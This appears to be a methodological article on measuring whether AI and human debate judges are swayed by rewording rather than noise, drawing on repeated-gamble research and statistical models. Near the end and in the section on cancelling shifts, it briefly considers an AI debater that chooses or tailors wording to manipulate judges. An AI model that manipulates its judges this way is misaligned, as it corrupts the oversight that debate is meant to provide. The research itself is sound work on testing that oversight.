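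Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 3.4 to 5.7 points on the three tasks with two possible answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues set the smallest effect of interest at 2 points after seeing the first judge's results. They treated companies rather than models as the independent units because models from the same company may share weaknesses. In that analysis, only the effects on coherence and on judging facts were clearly above 2 points.

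Both teams say testers must subtract the flip rate of a repeated prompt, but Lukassen and colleagues repeated only the original prompt, whereas Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated both the original and the reworded version. Suppose a judge always picks answer A with the original wording and picks it 80% of the time after a rewording. The two wordings then give different verdicts 20% of the time. The original wording never flips on a repeat, so the first method gives an excess of 20 points. The reworded version flips on 32% of its repeats, so the average for the two wordings is 16%, and the second method gives an excess of only 4 points, the square of the gap between 100% and 80%. The two methods give the same result when a judge's verdict never changes on a repeat of either wording, but otherwise their figures aren't comparable.

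Bellibatlu and colleagues stress that noise can make a judge look insensitive to wording. On the coherence task, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 38% of its ratings after a rewording and 33% on a plain repeat, and the 5-point difference could be due to chance. Llama 3 8B also changed 33% after a rewording but none on a repeat. DeepSeek's smaller difference does not make it the more stable judge. The researchers therefore don't interpret a result when a judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats, which excluded 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. By that rule, the original CALM study's result for model names would not show that the names had no effect on GPT-4-Turbo, which repeated only 85.6% of its verdicts.

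They also tested one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, in two settings. Through a direct connection, it repeated 99.8% of its coherence ratings and kept 79.2% after a rewording. Through an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of 50, it repeated 68.4% and kept 56.0%. The measured drop from rewording was smaller through the harness, 12.4 points instead of 20.6, even though the judge was less reliable there on both measures.

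Careless rewording can produce the opposite error, making a judge look less consistent than it is. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which the researchers withdrew, one set of instructions reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that understood both sets of instructions had to change its answer, and the test counted the change as sensitivity to wording. The new version automatically checks for such reversals, but nobody independent has confirmed that the instructions in each of the 40 pairs ask for the same judgement.

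Bellibatlu and colleagues also describe a study by Yagubyan that repeated each evaluation 50 times and compared majority verdicts. Switching between instructions with the same meaning changed the majority in a quarter of cases. Comparisons of majorities also need a baseline, because a judge that picks each answer half the time will often produce different majorities in two batches of 50 runs with identical instructions.

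## Separating noise from sensitivity when the judges are human

To separate sensitivity from noise, testers compare how often verdicts change when a debate is reworded with how often they change when it is simply repeated. This is cheap with AI judges, which keep no memory of a prompt after answering it. A person needs weeks to forget a debate, expects pay for both readings, and may change in the meantime. People's verdicts are also less settled than those of most AI judges, which causes a problem even if they have forgotten the first reading. If a tester repeats only the original debate, verdicts can change as often on repetition as on rewording, even though the rewording had a large effect.

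Suppose judges read each debate twice, four weeks apart. The second transcript is either identical to the first or has one side's speeches reworded with their content unchanged. Let p be the probability that a judge chooses side A on the original and q the probability on the reworded version. By the earlier formulas, the flip rate is 2p(1 − p) for two readings of the original and p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) for one reading of each version. Subtracting the first from the second gives

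excess over a repeat of the original = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

The tester wants to know the shift, q − p, but the formula multiplies it by 1 − 2p. In every row of this table, the rewording produces a shift of 20 points.

| p | q | Flips, original twice | Flips, one of each | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 18% | 34% | 16 points |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 42% | 50% | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
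| 0.7 | 0.9 | 42% | 34% | −8 points |

At p = 0.5 the excess is zero whatever q is, because the verdict on the original is a coin toss and so matches any other verdict half the time, even if the rewording has made the judge certain. The excess is negative when the rewording makes a judge surer of the side he already favoured, because a surer judge flips less often.

These errors can hide an effect that is the same for everyone. Suppose a phrase raises every judge's probability of choosing side A by 20 percentage points, and half the judges start at 70% and half at 30%. The excess is −8 points for the first half and +8 for the second, so the average is zero.

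The excess worked well for most of the AI judges Lukassen and colleagues tested, whose p was close to 0 or 1. But it can miss the effect entirely when a person reads a close debate.

### Repeating both versions

The remedy is to have judges read the reworded version twice as well, as Bellibatlu and colleagues had AI judges do. Its flip rate is 2q(1 − q), and the baseline becomes the average of the two within-version rates:

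p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

This difference is never negative, and is zero only when p and q are equal. It is 4 points in every row of the table above, the square of 20 points (0.2² = 0.04). The equation holds for each pair of judge and debate, so it also holds for averages over any mix of judges and debates.

Here is a test of this kind with invented results. One hundred judges each read 12 debates, making 1,200 judge-debate pairs. A computer randomly assigns each judge three debates in each of four sequences.

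| First reading | Second reading | Pairs | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Reworded | Reworded | 300 | 72 (24%) |
| Original | Reworded | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| Reworded | Original | 300 | 96 (32%) |

Judges who read one of each version changed 186 of 600 verdicts, or 31%, which is 9 points above the within-version average of 22%. If the 1,200 pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 4 to 14 points. Each judge supplies 12 pairs, so they aren't quite independent, and the tester should calculate the interval by resampling whole judges and whole debates.

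The 9 points are an average of (p − q)², and different effects can produce the same average. A judge who goes from certain of A to certain of B contributes 1, so the average is 9 points if 9% of judge-debate pairs reverse this way and the rest hardly change. If the judges who reverse are as unsteady as everyone else, each reversal contributes less, and about 16% of pairs must reverse to produce the same average. The average is also 9 points if the rewording moves every judge by 30 points, because 0.3² = 0.09. The tester can't determine which of these happened from the three flip rates alone.

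### The average shift and shifts that cancel

A tester can also estimate the effect of a rewording without any repeats. She randomly assigns some judges to the original and others to the reworded version, then compares the share of each group that chooses side A, as Liu and colleagues did with their detective stories.

This design estimates the average of q − p, so it misses shifts that cancel. Suppose technical jargon impresses half the judges and raises their probability of choosing the side that uses it by 30 points, but irritates the other half and lowers theirs by 30. The average shift is zero, and more judges won't change that. The design with both repeats would find a difference of 9 points. The two quantities are related by a standard identity:

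average of (q − p)² = (average shift)² + variance of the shifts

Using different judges for each version can reveal some of the variance in a rewording's effect. If the rewording helps side A in one debate and hurts it in another, a tester with enough judges per debate will see both effects. But she can't see whether it pushes some judges of the same debate toward side A and others away, because that requires knowing how the same person reacts to both versions.

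Shifts in verdicts that cancel out across judges matter less if the debater can't tell the judges apart, because a phrase that wins over as many people as it loses gives the debater no advantage. A debater that knew its judge could use the phrase only on people it would win over. Liu and colleagues note that they did not tailor their rhetoric to individual participants, and that personalisation would leave more room for manipulation.

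For a shift in one direction, though, comparing separate groups is far cheaper. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% at the 5% significance level, the number of judges needed for each version is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The number of judges needed grows with the inverse square of the shift, so detecting a fall from 70% to 65% takes about 1,370 judges per version.

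Flip rates are poor at detecting sensitivity to rewording because the difference between them depends on the square of the shift. If every judge's probability of choosing a given side moves from 0.7 to 0.6, the flip rate between the two versions is only one point higher than the average flip rate within each version. Detecting that difference would take about 29,000 pairs of readings in each of three groups, one that reads the original twice, one that reads the reworded version twice and one that reads both. Detecting the 9-point difference in the invented results would take only about 290 pairs per group.

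Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes. At that rate, 700 people who each read one debate cost $3,150. The 2,400 readings in the invented test would cost $10,800, or somewhat less if experienced judges needed less instruction. The extra money gives the tester both measures, because the first round already contains 600 verdicts on each version from people who have not seen that debate before. These 1,200 verdicts are somewhat less informative than 1,200 from different people would be, because each judge gives 12 of them.

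### What researchers learned from repeated gambles

Psychologists and economists who study choices between gambles had a similar problem decades before anyone tested debate judges. Their theories predict whether and how a choice should change when the experimenter changes the problem, but people often choose differently even when the problem is identical. According to Birnbaum (2013), the models that now separate real changes in preference from error go back to a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic. They wanted to know whether people really preferred different lotteries when they evaluated them in two different ways, so they had to work out how many reversals error alone would produce.

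Later experiments collected many repeats. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave 80 people 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two separate occasions. The resulting 200 choices per person were enough to fit every theory to each person separately, as Harrison and Rutström (2009) describe in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*. Judging 200 debates at 15 minutes each would take one person 50 hours, so a debate tester has to pool data from many people.

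*Consistent inconsistencies?* comes closest to a test of rewording. Participants chose between a sure amount and a lottery, once with the options described as gains and once with them described as losses. Taking the sure amount under the first description and the lottery under the second suggests sensitivity to the description. Participants also made some choices twice within a few minutes, which measures how unstable their preferences are. This second measure is needed because unstable preferences can produce the same switch. Someone who takes the sure amount 70% of the time under either description will take it under the first and the lottery under the second on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of occasions.

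*Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) describes the most explicit method, the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person has one true preference for each problem within a block of choices, and reports the opposite with probability e, which is less than one half. Two answers to the same problem within a block then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), the same formula as for a judge with p = 1 − e. If 32% of answers change, e is 0.2.

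They applied the model to choices in which one gamble is better than the other by any reasonable standard. In one choice, the first urn holds 90 tickets worth $96, five worth $14 and five worth $12, and the second holds 85 worth $96, five worth $90 and ten worth $12. The first urn is better because, for any amount, it gives an equal or better chance of winning at least that much. Yet the 102 students in the two experiments chose the worse gamble at a median rate of 69%, even though ten of them would play one of their chosen gambles for real money.

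A high rate of bad choices doesn't prove that anyone prefers the bad gamble. The paper illustrates this with two invented participants, Jane and Joe, who each answer two versions of the problem in 20 blocks.

| | Jane | Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Worse gamble both times | 2 | 4 |
| Worse gamble once | 9 | 4 |
| Better gamble both times | 9 | 12 |
| Share of all choices for the worse gamble | 33% | 30% |
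| Estimated error rate e | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Double errors expected from error alone | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Jane chose the worse gamble more often than Joe, but her many reversals imply an error rate high enough to explain all of her bad choices. Joe rarely contradicted himself, so his four blocks with two bad choices each are very unlikely to be slips. Birnbaum and Bahra estimate that he truly preferred the worse gamble in about 24% of blocks.

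A debate tester could use the same reasoning if each judge read the original twice and the reworded version twice. If e is 0.2, a judge whose true choice is the same for both versions has a 5% chance of giving one verdict both times on the original and the opposite verdict both times on the reworded version. The chance is 41% for a judge whose true choice reverses. That difference is large enough to estimate how many choices truly reversed, which the three flip rates couldn't show. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, collected four judgments of each problem from each of 220 people and fitted two error rates to every problem instead of one.

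The true-and-error model also provides a check for drift. If responses change only through random error, changes in each direction should be about equally common. Birnbaum and Bahra's hypothetical participant Jake reverses himself in 16 of 20 blocks, 14 times in the same direction, so the model can't describe him. Similarly, if judges who read an unchanged debate twice mostly move from side A to side B, random error isn't the only cause.

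Not everyone accepts that people have true preferences that hold for a block and can change between blocks. Birnbaum and Bahra contrast their model with that of Regenwetter and colleagues, in which a person's choices are independent draws with probabilities that stay fixed throughout the study. The identity for (p − q)² needs only that the verdicts be independent once p and q are given, so it holds even if a judge's p is simply a probability. But the estimates of 16% and 41% assume that a wavering judge has a settled answer and makes mistakes in reporting it, which isn't true of a judge who finds both sides equally convincing.

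### Memory, learning and drift

Students who chose between gambles could answer the same problem several times in one session without much risk of remembering it. In Birnbaum and Bahra's second experiment, at least 107 other choices separated any two presentations of a problem. A debate judge would need almost 27 hours to read that many debates, so people who test debate judges have to rely on a delay between readings.

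If judges remember an exact repeat better than a reworded one, a rewording can seem to affect verdicts when it doesn't. Suppose the rewording has no effect and judges without any memory would flip on 22% of second readings in every condition. Suppose also that judges recall and repeat their first verdict on 30% of identical transcripts but only 10% of reworded ones. The flip rate then falls to 15.4% within versions and 19.8% across versions. This 4.4-point difference is the same as if the rewording had shifted every judge's probability of giving a particular verdict by 21 points.

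It is uncertain whether memory is this lopsided in practice. The hate-speech labels that Abercrombie and colleagues collected in two languages point the other way, but the study was too small to rule the problem out. Debate judges who have spent 15 minutes on a transcript may also remember it better than annotators remember a one-line comment.

Learning and drift raise the baseline, which is the flip rate on plain repeats. If a judge's probability of giving a particular verdict on the original moves from p₁ in the first round to p₂ in the second, his flip rate is (p₁ − p₂)² higher than the average for two judges who stay at p₁ and p₂. A judge who moves from 0.6 to 0.8 because he has learned to check quotations flips on 44% of repeats, while judges who stay at 0.6 and 0.8 flip on 40% on average. If the reworded versions came back sooner than the plain repeats, the judge would have less time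 to change before seeing them, so the tester would subtract too much and could overlook a real effect.

Studies of choices between gambles suggest that people often become more consistent with experience, but not always. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, found that noise faded for some people and persisted for others. *Repeated experience and consistent risk preferences* (2023) found that people who had repeatedly done risk-preference tasks made more consistent choices. The order of problems may matter less. In two experiments that controlled the order, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) found strong evidence that it had no effect on consistency, which points to noise within the person. However, choosing between gambles takes seconds, and a long debate may affect the next verdict more than one gamble affects the next choice.

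Equal delays and counterbalancing deal with most of this. Counterbalancing means that half the judges who see both versions read the original first and half read the reworded version first, as in the four sequences above. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities on the reworded version in the two rounds. The difference between the flip rates then equals

(p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂)

This is the shift in the first round multiplied by the shift in the second. If judges drift between rounds but the rewording moves them equally in both, the drift cancels out of the result. If experience shrinks the rewording's effect from 30 points to 10, the result is 3 points instead of 9 and reflects neither round exactly.

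A long delay between verdicts is usually safer than a short one, because the effects of drift cancel out but those of memory don't. After the second verdict, the tester can ask whether the judge recognised the debate and what verdict he remembers giving, then check whether the result changes when judges who remembered are excluded. She should also withhold the right answers until the second round is over.

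A longer delay means more people drop out. If only 16 in 30 return, as in Abercrombie and colleagues' four-task experiment, the tester has to recruit nearly 190 people to finish with 100. Those who return may be more conscientious than those who don't, in which case their flip rates would underestimate the original group's.

Even with equal delays, a judge who has read the plain original may find the jargon in the reworded version easier to follow, and so react to it less than he would have at first sight. Only fresh judges avoid this problem, and the first-round verdicts already come from fresh judges, so no extra judging is needed. If the average shift is much larger in the first round than in the second, carry-over or learning is a likely reason.

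### A model of every verdict

Flip rates discard information, since they show that a verdict changed but not in which direction. A mixed-effects logistic model uses every verdict. It estimates the average effect of the rewording together with the spread of other influences, such as differences between judges. With repeated verdicts, a tester can add terms for judge i and debate j to Liu and colleagues' model:

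logit P(A) = α + uᵢ + vⱼ + wᵢⱼ + βx

As before, α is the overall lean towards side A, β is the average effect of the rewording, and x is +1, −1 or 0 depending on which side, if either, has the reworded speeches. The new terms are:

- uᵢ is the judge's own lean towards side A in every debate, which is level noise.
- vⱼ is the strength of side A's case in that debate.
- wᵢⱼ is the judge's particular reaction to that debate, which is stable pattern noise.

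Occasion noise has no term because it is the randomness left over when P(A) is between 0 and 1. The repeated verdicts make it possible to estimate the spread of wᵢⱼ. If the tester leaves wᵢⱼ out, the model treats two verdicts by one judge on one debate as independent, and the interval for β can be too narrow.

The effect β is measured in log-odds, so the same β moves undecided judges more than settled ones. A β of 0.44 raises a 60% chance of choosing side A to 70%, but a 90% chance only to 93%. Assuming this pattern is reasonable, given that edits mostly reversed AI judges' close calls, but it may not hold for people. To report the effect in percentage points, the tester should use the fitted model to predict the share choosing side A with and without the rewording, averaged over judges and debates.

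As written, the model gives everyone the same β, so it misses shifts that cancel out. If β can vary between judges and between debates, the model can estimate how much the shifts differ. If the average β is near zero and the spread is wide, the rewording moves people in opposite directions. The spread between debates is hard to estimate from only a few of them. The four stories in Liu and colleagues' experiment would be too few, and 12 would give only a rough figure. A term for the round, which the formula above leaves out, absorbs any general drift towards one side.

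Lukassen and colleagues fitted a mixed model to AI judges to predict whether a verdict flips, instead of the verdict itself. That works when judges seldom flip by chance. Human judges would flip by chance so often that the model's predictions would mostly reflect which debates were close.

### When a test finds nothing

Suppose 50 judges read the original and 50 others read the reworded version, and 35 of the first group and 30 of the second choose side A. The difference isn't statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that the judges are robust to rewording. The 95% interval for the change in side A's share runs from a rise of 9 points to a fall of 29. If the true probabilities were 70% and 60%, a test of this size would detect the difference only 18% of the time.

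The same holds for Liu and colleagues' four separate interventions, where the interval for verbosity reached 22.3 points. The AI judge Solar Decide is a similar case. It had three biases, the fewest of the eight decision models in Lukassen and colleagues' study, but seven of its 12 tests were unclear because its own inconsistency had widened the intervals.

Equivalence testing tries to show that a shift is too small to matter. The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest shift that would matter, such as 5 points. One standard procedure then runs two tests, each at the 5% level. One tests the hypothesis that the shift is +5 points or more, and the other that it is −5 points or less. If both hypotheses are rejected, the tester concludes that the shift is smaller than the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. Lukassen and colleagues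 used a similar but stricter rule when they reported that an AI judge had no bias in a test, requiring the whole 95% interval for the excess to lie below 5 points. The tester must choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise she can always find one that the data satisfy.

The margin should depend on what the verdicts are for. If a rewording lowers every judge's chance of being right from 70% to 65%, the error rate of an 11-judge panel rises from 8% to 15%. A margin of 5 points may therefore be too generous for close debates, but smaller margins require more judges. If 70% of judges would choose side A on either version, a tester needs about 1,440 judges per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point shift, and about 360 per version for a 10-point shift.

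An upper bound is much harder to get for shifts that cancel. Suppose the 1,200-pair test had found a difference of 1 point between the flip rates instead of 9. The upper bound on that difference would be about 5 points, which still allows the rewording to have moved every judge by 22 points, since 0.22² ≈ 0.05. To show that the typical shift is under 10 points, the tester would have to push the bound below 1 point. That takes more than 42,000 judge-debate pairs, which probably no one would fund. A realistic human test can put a tight limit on the average shift but only a loose one on shifts that differ from judge to judge.

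Any bound also applies only to the kind of rewording that the tester tried, and a trained debater will have chosen its wording from many. The tester could let an AI debater search for effective wordings against one group of judges, then measure the effect of the best one on a new group. The first group's verdicts would overstate that effect, because the wording was selected for how strongly it appeared to influence them.
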